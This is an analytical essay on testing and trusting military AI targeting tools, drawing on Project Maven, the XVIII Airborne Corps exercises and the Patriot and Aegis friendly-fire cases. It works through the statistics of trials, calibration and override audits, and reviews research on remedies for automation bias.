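One cause of poor early performance is a shortage of suitable images. Training a single detector can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and armed forces often haven't kept them. When the Maven team tried to build a detector for submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The team eventually got the data, after some resistance from the Navy.

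Software can also perform badly because its training pictures came from the wrong place. Maven's early software labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan a year later it labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of yellow dust. In early 2022 the detectors performed badly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A commander therefore can't assume that a success rate measured in one place will hold in another.

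Users also need time to learn what a system is good for. The operators in Somalia at first found Maven so useless that it "may as well have been in a closet", according to Manson's book, quoted in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). After a contractor worked with them, they found that the models could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. The operators had found a use for the software even though it was still wrong more than half the time.

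### How accurate were Maven's first detectors?

The official account of the first deployment was much more positive. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (December 2017) reported that a team of 12 had put algorithms into combat use after less than eight months of development. The algorithms labelled people, cars and types of building in video from ScanEagle, a small drone. A few days into the trial, the algorithms were right about 60 percent of the time. The team refined the software six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80 percent.

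Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, explained that the developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of old drone video. The new location had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that hadn't appeared in some of the videos. He called the deployment "prototype warfare", meaning that nobody should expect too much yet. Analysts corrected the software's wrong labels, and their corrections helped improve it.

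The figure of 80 percent right is hard to reconcile with Manson's finding that the detections were wrong more than half the time. Government Executive places the trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, while Manson places the first deployment in Somalia, so the two accounts may describe different trials. Both figures could also be true of the same trial if an official reported the share of vehicles found and an operator complained about the share of detections that were wrong. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software draws boxes around 80 of them and around 100 rocks and shadows. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 boxes, or 56 percent, are wrong.

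The rise from 60 to 80 percent in eight days is encouraging, but some of it may have come from fitting the software to one stretch of ground. Later figures don't show steady improvement. In the Pentagon's 2024 data, described earlier, Maven was right only about 60 percent of the time. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven went into use in Ukraine, it still produced ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it searched, which would leave analysts with 10,000 to reject in a search of 1,000 square kilometres. These figures cover different places, sensors and versions, so they don't establish a trend, and none of them describes the models in use in 2026.

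### How a good project dies and a bad one survives

Even a good detector will often fail in front of an audience. If it is right 90 percent of the time and a general watches it label five unrelated pictures, he has a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake. The mistake may be ridiculous, like the flying school bus, because software doesn't make the same errors as people. Experiments by Dietvorst and his colleagues suggest that he will then lose more confidence in the algorithm than he would in an analyst who made the same mistake.

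The people running a project may be in a weak position to defend a system that performs badly at first. Probasco found that those who built Maven for the XVIII Airborne Corps met friction because they crossed organisational boundaries and disrupted the Pentagon's usual way of awarding contracts. Money for the intelligence community's original plans went to artillery instead, which gave some people a reason to welcome a failure. Soldiers also had doubts, and one said "This s--- don't work" of the early system.

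A successful demonstration can mislead a senior audience just as badly. Before Maven existed, a colleague of Drew Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, who soon approved the project. Maven eventually became useful, but the demonstration was poor evidence that it would, because the startup had trained the model for that purpose.

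A later effort to put Maven's algorithms on drones has gone less well. Its developers collected huge amounts of data on Chinese ships and showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025 that the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told Bateman that the effort then partly failed. Fitting the software to many kinds of drone was difficult, the algorithms arrived late, and officials fought among themselves. Most of these were not problems with recognition, which the demonstration had tested.

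A leader's enthusiasm can also make bad news harder to report. Cukor pushed Maven through years of resistance, and his intensity is part of the reason it survived. But the Marine Corps reprimanded him for overseeing a toxic culture in the team, and people who fear their boss are less likely to tell him that something doesn't work. A determined sponsor can also explain any failure by saying that the system needs more data. Maven did need more data, but a sponsor could sincerely say the same about a project that will never work, so the claim shouldn't count as evidence for continuing.

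### The XVIII Airborne Corps

In 2020 General Michael Kurilla, then the corps's commander, told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". Scarlet Dragon began that year as a table-top exercise in a basement, according to the U.S. Army's *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*. The first Maven test in August 2020 did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. They quote Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the artillery officer in charge of the work, as saying that it showed "the art of the possible".

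C4ISRNET reports that the early exercises were basic. In the first, in late 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite pictures for an inflatable tank standing in the open. The system took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, to send the tank's position to a Marine missile unit, which hit it. A real tank would probably have left by then. By August 2024 the corps had run at least ten rounds of experiments, and its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said the same step took less than a minute.

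The corps improved the system in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release, timed to match the exercises. Soldiers therefore used each new version within about three months, and everyone could see whether it worked. O'Callaghan set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements, so the developers could abandon an approach without breaking a contract. There was time for about six cycles between August 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

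The suppliers' engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises and deployed with them, teaching them to use the system and noting what frustrated them. Managers sometimes gave two suppliers the same task and compared the results, and they dropped suppliers as well as adding them. A separate company, MORSE Corporation, tested the system continuously, so the suppliers weren't the only judges of their own work. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Probasco calls this justified scepticism. It is a good sign, because soldiers who felt obliged to make a general's favourite project look good would probably have left the algorithms on.

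Kurilla also helped by judging the project on how efficient it made targeting. With that measure, he would have noticed if the software met every deadline but was useless in a headquarters. It also left the team free to change direction. His successor, General Christopher Donahue, kept supporting the work, so it continued after Kurilla left to lead Central Command.

The corps' early failures also happened out of public view. According to Shephard Media's *AUSA 2021* (2021), the first exercise that the corps publicised was its fourth, which ended on 7 October 2021. By then all six US armed services were taking part. An officer who observed a later exercise for the Army said that holding many events let the corps tackle small problems "with less stress". If the corps had invited reporters to watch the inflatable tank in 2020, they might have focused on the 12-hour delay.

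The first tests showed leaders that the parts could work together, though slowly and on an easy target. This was weak evidence that the system would work well in war, but it was enough to justify another 90 days. Some companies worked at a loss, so they carried part of the financial risk. Later, the times were much shorter and the targeting cell had 20 people. These results show that the corps had built a fast system, but they don't show whether it was accurate. MORSE's tests may have measured its errors, but Probasco doesn't report their results.

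The war in Ukraine was then a harder test. The corps sent people to Europe, and the detectors performed poorly in the early weeks. Staff gathered more satellite pictures, asked suppliers to retrain the models overnight, and used the long Russian column outside Kyiv as training material. By May 2022 the corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces. Kraus reports 70 on some days and a daily record of 267. Managers also kept the project going by discarding most of its algorithms, cutting more than 1,500 to about two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021 and 2022.

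The case may make persistence look wiser than it usually is. Probasco chose it because it was a success, and nobody has published a comparable study of units that held regular exercises, placed engineers beside soldiers and still ended up with a useless system. The corps also had unusual advantages, including a three-star commander who wanted the system, an officer who understood both artillery and contracts, and a war that produced new data every day.

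### Patriot, Aegis and the choice of default

Armed forces can also use doctrine, training and default settings to affect how much people rely on a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two air-defence systems that work in much the same way, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. Operators can identify each radar track by hand or let the system do it. In a semi-automatic mode, the system picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire. In a fully automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless someone stops it.

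The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time. Critics said crew training relied on "rote drills" instead of judgement. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

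In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot crews shot down the British and American aircraft described earlier. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and machine failures. It found the displays, software and operating philosophy badly suited to the mission.

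Turning off the automatic mode wasn't enough to prevent these errors. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a track the system had misidentified. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in practice fully automatic. Crews who have practised accepting the system's identifications at full speed will probably keep accepting them when they have to press a button to confirm.

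The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified officers and sailors help to identify aircraft on an Aegis ship, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty, and tells crews to have as many aircraft as possible check an unidentified contact. But if time is short and they get no correct reply, it tells them to assume that the contact is an enemy. Leaving the decision to people therefore doesn't make a force cautious if they are instructed to treat uncertainty as a threat.

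In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first Aegis ships, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

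Researchers disagree slightly about what went wrong. The West Point study describes the crew as rejecting a correct identification, but Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information at all. If the crew saw the right answer and didn't believe it, they needed better grounds for trusting the system, but if they misread the display under stress, they needed a clearer display and more practice under pressure.

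The comparison shows that two services can teach opposite habits with similar technology, but it doesn't show which habit is safer. The disasters happened 15 years apart in different wars, and the comparison doesn't count the decisions each service's crews got right. Patriot's history does suggest that early success can be dangerous. Patriot did well in its first war, so its crews had less reason to ask whether it would do as well in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The XVIII Airborne Corps, by contrast, kept testing after a poor first trial.

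### When does failure become unacceptable?

The corps could tolerate its first failures because the target was an inflatable tank. If the algorithm had chosen a shed, the exercise would have wasted a missile and some time. The same mistake over a town could kill a family, and it would teach the developers roughly the same thing. The communities under Maven's drones in Somalia hadn't agreed to take part in a trial. Civilian deaths rose there, for reasons that remain disputed.

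Exercises can be dangerous too. Manson told Bateman about a test in which an autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while another boat was towing it out to sea. It turned, capsized the towing boat and headed towards the captain, who was in the water. The team stopped the tests and wrote new safety procedures. The captain at least worked for the project and knew it was a test, and someone had the authority to stop it at once.

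Military organisations can catch many early failures in testing, before anyone's life depends on the system. In July 2026 soldiers at Fort Benning spent three weeks assessing software that lets a small drone recognise and hunt enemy drones. Defense Daily's *Media Gaggle With Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley* reports that the software was improving but still needed work. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the Army is also adapting another target-recognition tool with feedback from an operational unit, and plans a live flight test in Arizona.

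A good record on the range still doesn't prove that a system is ready. Exercise planners rarely fill the area with water tankers, ambulances and people carrying pipes. A detector that has only had to find tanks among trees may do well on the range and badly in a town. An exercise meant to prepare for strikes near civilians should therefore include many things that look like targets and aren't, and staff should score the false nominations as carefully as the hits.

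### Should armed forces learn during live operations?

According to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), Cukor pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in real wars. He thought the software would improve only if troops took it to war while it was still unreliable, and that younger troops would learn to use and trust it only that way.

Maven's history partly supports him. Shanahan's team discovered the errors with scrub and animals only after deployment, and fixed many of them within days. No American exercise had prepared the detectors for Russian tanks without turrets. Enemies also change their methods in ways exercise planners won't predict, so a force that waits for a perfect test may enter its next war with outdated software.

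Waiting can also lead to deaths if the software would have prevented a mistake. American forces were once about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the Maven team later ran the same video through its software, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. After the strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians in 2021, a member of the team claimed that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the project. Nobody can test that claim, because it depends on whether the software would have detected the civilians and whether someone would have acted on the warning.

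But the shepherd example also weakens Cukor's argument, because the team learned what the software could do from a recording, without anyone having to rely on it during the strike. A force can do the same with live video by running the new software beside its existing process, as suggested earlier, and not acting on the labels. Developers can then see how the software handles scrub, animals and new kinds of tank. Officers can't learn this way how they will behave when they rely on the labels under pressure, so some of the learning that Cukor wanted requires real use. That could start with tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as choosing which video an analyst should watch first.

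War also gives poor feedback on the worst mistakes. An analyst corrects the software within seconds if it labels a cloud as a bus. But if it helps to mark a farmer as a fighter and a missile kills him, the force may record a dead fighter and train the next version on that record. Strikes show much more clearly whether the missile hit than whether the person was a lawful target.

In Ukraine, responsibility for the results was divided as well. The corps suggested points, and Ukrainian forces decided whether to attack them. This kept an independent decision between detection and attack, but the people improving the software weren't the ones choosing targets. The developers could learn much from the partnership only if the Ukrainians told them which points were wrong, and the published accounts give no figures on such reports.

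Live learning is easier to justify when the system's output can only add caution or information than when it can lead directly to a strike on a person. Cukor later spoke of "dark parts" to the technology and told Manson, "Let's make sure that we know those flaws as we wield this technology." Finding those flaws before using the system would have required more testing than he had been willing to wait for.

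### How long does it take to know whether a system works?

Suppose 60 percent of the attack warnings from a headquarters' own analysts turn out to be right. A supplier says that its tool's hit rate, the share of its warnings that are right, will be 70 percent. The staff score each of the tool's warnings as right or wrong once they know whether the attack happened. (They would also have to count the attacks that each method missed, which this example leaves out.) How many warnings do they need to score before they can tell a hit rate of 70 percent from one of 60 percent?

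By the usual standard, the staff accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of finding one if the tool really does reach 70 percent. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second:

cases needed = ((1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6))²

This comes to about 180. If the tool gives two warnings a week that the staff can score, the trial takes some 90 weeks, or about 21 months. The time depends heavily on how much better the tool is:

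| Tool's true hit rate | Scored cases needed to tell it from 60% | Weeks at two a week |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | about 740 | 370 |
| 70% | about 180 | 90 |
| 80% | about 42 | 21 |
| 90% | about 16 | 8 |

The calculation treats the analysts' 60 percent as known exactly. If the staff had to measure both methods on separate sets of cases, they would need about 360 cases per method.

A first trial of ten warnings can mislead in either direction. A tool with a true hit rate of 70 percent will get five or fewer of its first ten warnings right about 15 percent of the time, while a tool that is no better than the analysts will get seven or more right about 38 percent of the time. A sceptical commander could therefore use real results to justify cancelling the good tool after five weeks, and an enthusiastic one could use them to justify adopting the ordinary tool.

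The XVIII Airborne Corps avoided much of this problem because it was mostly testing object detection. Analysts can score 180 pictures in a day, though the pictures must show different objects, because 180 frames of the same truck provide little more evidence than one. Attack warnings come far more slowly. If 180 warnings took ninety weeks to collect, that would span seven of the corps's 90-day development cycles, and each version of the software would have only about 26 scored warnings before the next one replaced it. A force that improves a forecasting tool this quickly will therefore struggle to measure its performance properly.

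If nobody sets the rules beforehand, people will tend to stop the trial when the results suit them. If the tool is exactly as good as the analysts and staff check for a significant difference ten times at regular intervals, the chance that at least one check will wrongly show a difference is about 19 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single check. Staff can also change what counts as a right answer, for example by counting a prediction as correct when the attack came a day late, or blame the bad weeks on a version that the supplier has since replaced.

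Before the first warning, the commander could write down that the trial will run for 182 cases, that the tool passes if at least 123 warnings are right, and that the trial stops early if fewer than 20 of the first 40 are right. A tool with a 70 percent hit rate would fail that early check less than 1 percent of the time, and one with a 40 percent hit rate nearly nine times in ten. The rules should specify who scores the warnings, preferably someone who doesn't work for the supplier or the sponsor, and whether a new version restarts the count. If the tool could contribute to a strike, its use should stop after a single wrongful nomination gets past the reviewers, and not resume until someone has found out why.

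A tool with a 70 percent hit rate would fall short of the target of 123 about one time in five, so falling short wouldn't prove that the tool is useless. If a warning only means doubling the guard, a commander might reasonably use the tool on weaker evidence before the 90-week count ends. She should decide this in advance too, because it is easy to relax the standard once everyone has got used to the tool.

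She also has to keep the old method running, or she won't be able to stop using the new system. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Once a headquarters has shut those down and moved their staff elsewhere, it may keep using Maven even after a clear failure.

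## How can a leader's scepticism be matched to a system's reliability?

A commander can use the scored cases from a trial to decide whether to keep a tool and how far to discount its output. An officer who calls herself sceptical might read an 80 percent warning as 70 percent or ignore it. Nobody can tell whether she doubts the tool too much or too little without a record of what it forecast, what she did and what happened.

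### Does 80 percent mean 80 percent?

A forecaster is well calibrated if attacks happen about as often as its forecasts predict. For example, attacks should follow about 40 percent of the forecasts that gave a 40 percent chance of one. Staff can check this by grouping past forecasts by their stated probability and comparing it with the share of forecasts in each group that were followed by an attack. Suppose a tool has made 100 weekly forecasts, and attacks came in 16 of those weeks.

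| Tool's forecast | Number of forecasts | Attacks | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 40% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Statisticians call a graph of the last column against the first a calibration curve. For a perfectly calibrated tool it is a straight diagonal line. This tool's curve falls below the diagonal because its higher forecasts are overconfident. The commander should therefore take a forecast of 10 percent at face value and halve a forecast of 40 or 80 percent.

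The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, measures how much this correction improves accuracy. Among the ten forecasts of 80 percent, each of the four attacks adds 0.04 (0.2 squared) and each of the six quiet weeks adds 0.64 (0.8 squared), for a total of 4.0. The other two groups add 5.4 and 6.0, so the score over all 100 forecasts is 15.4 divided by 100, or 0.154. Forecasting the base rate of 16 percent every week would have scored 0.134, which is better. If the commander reads 40 as 20 and 80 as 40, the score improves to 0.126, so the tool's forecasts are more useful than the base rate, but only when the commander discounts them.

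The corrected score makes the system look slightly more reliable than it is because the correction comes from the same 100 weeks, so the staff should test the correction on new weeks. The top group is also small, and four attacks in ten weeks are compatible with a true attack rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The staff can be fairly sure that 80 percent is too high, but much less sure that 40 percent is right. They should also draw the same curve for their own officers, who may be too cautious, as the Canadian analysts were, and need the opposite correction.

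### When is a probability high enough to act on?

A good probability still doesn't tell a commander what to do, because that depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the chance of an attack tonight is p. If she doubles the guard and nothing happens, she pays the cost of a false alarm. If she doesn't and the attack comes, she pays the cost of a miss. On average, doubling the guard costs (1 − p) × false alarm, and leaving it alone costs p × miss. Doubling the guard is cheaper when the second number is larger, which rearranges to:

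p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, through tired soldiers and a cancelled patrol, and a miss does 9, the threshold for acting is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. Warnings from the tool in the earlier example are right only 12.5 percent of the time, but they can still justify reinforcing a post, because ignoring one would do 1.125 units of harm on average and acting on it would do 0.875.

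That margin is narrow, and it assumes that the extra guards would prevent all the harm. If they would prevent only half, the preventable harm from a miss falls to 4.5 and the threshold rises to 18 percent, so the same warning no longer justifies the response.

For a strike, a false alarm is worse than a miss, because it means killing people in the wrong truck, while a miss means that a launcher gets away. If the commander considers the wrong strike 19 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 95 percent, and if she considers it 99 times as bad, it rises to 99 percent. To strike on a warning with a 12.5 percent chance of being right, she would have to consider a launcher's escape more than seven times as bad as hitting the wrong target.

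Passing the threshold doesn't make a strike lawful, since the duties under Article 57 still apply. Besides striking or holding fire, the commander can usually look again. If the staff put the chance that the truck is a launcher at 90 percent and she requires 95, another picture may resolve the doubt with little effort.

How bad each kind of error would be is a value judgement, so the commander should make it, preferably before she sees a tempting target. CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system, and to have units ready to change its settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. She could apply this advice by writing down a threshold for each kind of action, which would also keep her from relying on the supplier's default setting.

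### What does an override audit show?

Staff can score an officer's scepticism in the same way. Suppose an officer has reviewed 200 recommendations, and later evidence shows that 160 were right.

| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 130 | 20 |
| Rejected | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 |

He made 150 correct decisions, by accepting 130 right recommendations and rejecting 20 wrong ones. His doubts were better than chance, since rejecting 50 recommendations at random would have left him with about 130 correct decisions. But on a simple count he would have done better to accept every recommendation, which would have given him 160.

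A simple count treats both mistakes as equally bad. Compared with accepting everything, he avoided 20 wrong acceptances and made 30 wrong rejections. His scepticism therefore helps only if a wrong acceptance does more than 1.5 times (30 ÷ 20) as much harm as a wrong rejection. The next table adds a third policy, rejecting everything, and sets the harm from a wrong rejection at 1.

| Policy | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Total cost if a wrong acceptance costs 1 | 3 | 19 |
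|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 40 | 0 | 40 | 120 | 760 |
| The officer's choices | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 | 410 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

His judgement is the best of the three policies only when a wrong acceptance does between 1.5 and 6.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Below that range, as when a recommendation only moves a drone to look at a road, he should accept every recommendation. Above it, as with strikes, he lets through so many wrong recommendations that rejecting everything would do less harm. This doesn't rule out strikes, but he needs better evidence than this level of checking provides before he approves one.

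The audit also needs a record of the officer's own answers from before he saw the machine's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, points out that a person who accepts good advice may already have reached the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise notes that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person and the machine agreed at the start. Suppose the officer wrote his answers down first and disagreed with the machine in 78 of the 200 cases.

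| His first answer | Machine's answer | What he did | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switched | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Kept his answer | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Kept his answer | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Switched | 8 |

Researchers use the term "relative AI reliance" for the share of good corrections a person accepts, which here is 20 of 50, or 40 percent. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of bad advice he resists when he started out right, which is 20 of 28, or 71 percent. His larger problem is therefore that he rejects good corrections, which the 130 acceptances in the first table did not show. He and the machine also made the same mistake in 12 other cases, which a review of their disagreements would not find.

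An override rate alone is much less informative. In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to predict which inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. This may be blind compliance, but the figures don't establish that, because the 18 percent covers only the high-risk group and the system may be right about most of the others. Whether 18 percent is high enough to act on also depends on the action, as it does for attack warnings.

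Two problems make an override audit harder in war. Someone has to take new pictures of places the force decided not to strike to find out whether the rejected recommendations were right. Forty wrong recommendations are also a small sample, so if the officer caught 20 of them, his true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent.

### Which remedies work?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that most of the evidence shows people can't reliably oversee algorithms, and that rules that assume reliable oversight create a false sense of security. But according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. The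 effects found in such studies may run in the same direction in a targeting cell, but there is no good reason to expect them to be the same size.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on oversight, says that oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. These conditions help in choosing between remedies. An officer who catches half the errors may lack evidence, skill or the freedom to refuse, and a remedy for one of these does little for the others. The table gives a judgement on each remedy, and the evidence follows.

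| Remedy | Effect on automation bias | Effect on algorithm aversion | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on failures | Reduces it, sometimes only slightly | May increase it if people see only failures | Several experiments, mixed |
| Human judgement first | Preserves an independent view, but may not improve the final answer | May increase it | Several experiments, mixed |
| Showing sources | Reduces it | Reduces it | Few experiments |
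| Showing the age of data | Probably reduces it | Little effect expected | Case evidence |
| Planted errors | Probably reduce it | May increase it | Indirect |
| Local testing | Reduces it where the system is weak | Reduces it where the system is strong | Mostly reasoning |
| Independent second review | Reduces it if truly independent | Increases it if either reviewer can reject alone | Mixed |
| Protection for refusers | Probably reduces it | May increase it | Almost none |

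#### Training on failures

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students sorted invented tissue samples with help from an AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. Students told that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13 percent of those samples, compared with 20 percent for students told that 80 percent were correct and 29 percent for students given no accuracy figure. The warning did not measurably reduce accuracy on the samples where the AI was right. It therefore seems to have reduced automation bias without adding aversion to the AI, although the only clear difference was in the later trials, between students told the error rate and those given no figure.

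The third experiment was much less encouraging. Warned users still got 32 percent of the misleading samples wrong, compared with 35 percent for unwarned users and 4 percent for people working without AI. If a unit knows that its software fails on a certain kind of image, switching the software off for those images looks far better than warning analysts.

In the first experiment, the students who were given no accuracy figure made the closest guess at the system's error rate (22 percent, when it was 17), yet they followed its bad advice most often. Knowing how often a system errs isn't enough, because analysts can't tell from a general error rate which recommendation is wrong. Training should therefore teach them to recognise the conditions in which the system fails, such as when there is snow or when tankers resemble launchers.

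Training should also show a system's successes, in proportion to how often they occur. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression among the conditions that made people's reliance less appropriate. A course that covers only failures could make officers distrust a system that is usually right. Training also has to keep up with software changes. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla updated its driver-assistance software on two million cars in December 2023 to keep drivers attentive. The update came with a text summary that drivers could skip, and no training. CSET recommends exams for operators in lethal operations and regular recertification of units. These would make operators less likely to skip such a summary, but CSET does not provide a measurement of how much they help.

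#### Recording a human judgement first

Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI that was wrong in one case out of three. In that case, 66.2 percent of those who judged before seeing the advice got the verdict right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw it first. Writing down an answer first therefore greatly improved initial verdicts, but most of the advantage disappeared once that group saw the wrong advice and could revise. In the end, 43.2 percent of their final verdicts were right, against 34.2 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people gave a similar result.

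The wrong advice mostly made people unsure. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI. Another 32 chose the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt, which the researchers counted as inaccurate. In a targeting cell, "medium" could mean holding the target for another look, which is good when the machine is wrong but would be bad if it happened as often when the machine was right.

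Professionals also revise their answers after seeing an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own assessment moved about halfway towards the AI's, whether or not this improved their answer. The AI influenced them more under time pressure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, even after allowing for whether the person or the AI was right. That study had only 27 participants, but it suggests that committing to an answer can protect people from bad advice and also make them reject good advice.

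The officer's first answer is therefore most useful if nobody overwrites it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should settle disagreements. A headquarters could use this procedure for nominations of people and skip it for routine vehicle labels. It should also record the officer's confidence, so that the third party knows whether "not a launcher" was a guess.

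#### Showing sources and the age of data

There is little good evidence that explanations let people catch a machine's mistakes, as designers often hope they will. Raees and Papangelis found no effect on appropriate reliance from explanations based on examples or on the features behind an answer. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

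Sources seem to work better than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources encouraged people to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. It also cites work in which easily digested explanations reduced overreliance. Sources probably help because they make claims easier to check. An analyst can open the intercept behind a claim in seconds, whereas a paragraph about the model's reasoning gives her more to read and nothing to check it against.

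Studies conflict on whether confidence scores help people trust an AI the right amount. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which the scores improved the calibration of people's trust, but Raees and Papangelis found that showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect. A score can help only if it matches how often the AI is right, so "80 percent" from the overconfident tool above would make a leader's trust less well calibrated.

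The case for showing the age of data rests on Minab, where nobody challenged an old label. Palantir later added a feature that flags inconsistent intelligence, which shows that such a check is feasible. But too many flags would bring back the original problem. If a system marks every picture older than a week, its users will soon learn to ignore the mark. Kahn and colleagues describe how the pilots of Air France Flight 447 faced so many alerts in 2009 that they had great difficulty recognising that the aircraft had stalled.

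#### Planted errors and local tests

Managers sometimes show airport screeners images of fake weapons to keep them alert and to test them. No public experiment has tested planted errors in targeting, but related research supports the idea. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people caught more of an automated aid's failures when it failed more often, though they still caught fewer than people who worked by hand.

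Planted errors would also make checking more rewarding. The analyst in the earlier example found one error for every 17 hours of checking. With five planted errors added to each hundred labels, she would find one about every three hours. But she might become too suspicious and start rejecting good labels. To detect this, managers should also plant some unusual labels that they know to be right, such as one for a real launcher under an odd camouflage net, and count how many she rejects.

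Local testing helps people judge when to trust the system and when not to, so in principle it reduces both errors. The mammogram study mentioned earlier shows why the test must include hard cases. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was always right, to establish its credibility, and then 40 more, for which it was wrong 12 times. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The study can't show how much of this drop was due to the ten correct suggestions at the start, but if a headquarters tests software on ten easy pictures, its analysts will also begin by seeing it make no mistakes.

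Evidence of testing can also make people more willing to take advice, but the West Point cadets became more willing even when they were falsely told that testing had been done. A unit should therefore give its analysts the actual test figures from their own area.

#### Second reviewers and people who refuse

A second reviewer helps only if she doesn't copy the first. *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. But Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that improved reliance. The results may differ because crew members decide together, so one person's acceptance reassures the other.

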